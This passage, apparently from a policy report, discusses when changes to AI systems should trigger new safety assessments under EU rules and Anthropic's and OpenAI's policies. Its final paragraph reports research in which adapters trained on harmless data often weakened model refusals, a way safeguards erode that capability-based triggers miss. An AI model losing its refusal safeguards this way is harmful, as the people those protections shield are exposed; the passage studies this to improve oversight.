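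The definition is hard to apply to fragile systems. A provider that adds a module has to know whether the change affects compliance before it can tell whether a new assessment is due. If the module could disturb seemingly unrelated functions, the provider may have to retest them to find out. A small change to a fragile system is also more likely to meet the definition, although fragility is not one of its criteria.

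The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for providers of the most advanced models. The chapter covers large-scale risks, such as help with making weapons. Providers that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when a model gains new tools. They also agree to update their safety report if the model changes materially. Under the code, further training, extra tools or more computing time per answer could each cause such a change. Adding a module can therefore be a trigger in itself. Providers judge whether a change is material, with no instruction in the code to base this on fragility.

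AI companies' safety policies have used similar triggers. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic would repeat its full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or if six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 policy covered new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and major changes in how people could use an existing model, such as a significant new feature. Companies revise these policies often, so their current triggers may differ.

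These triggers are mostly designed to find dangerous new abilities. The size of the gain is a reasonable guide to those, but a poor one to whether old protections still work. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, even adapters trained on harmless data often weakened refusals. A threshold of a fourfold increase in computing power would be far too high to catch such a change.
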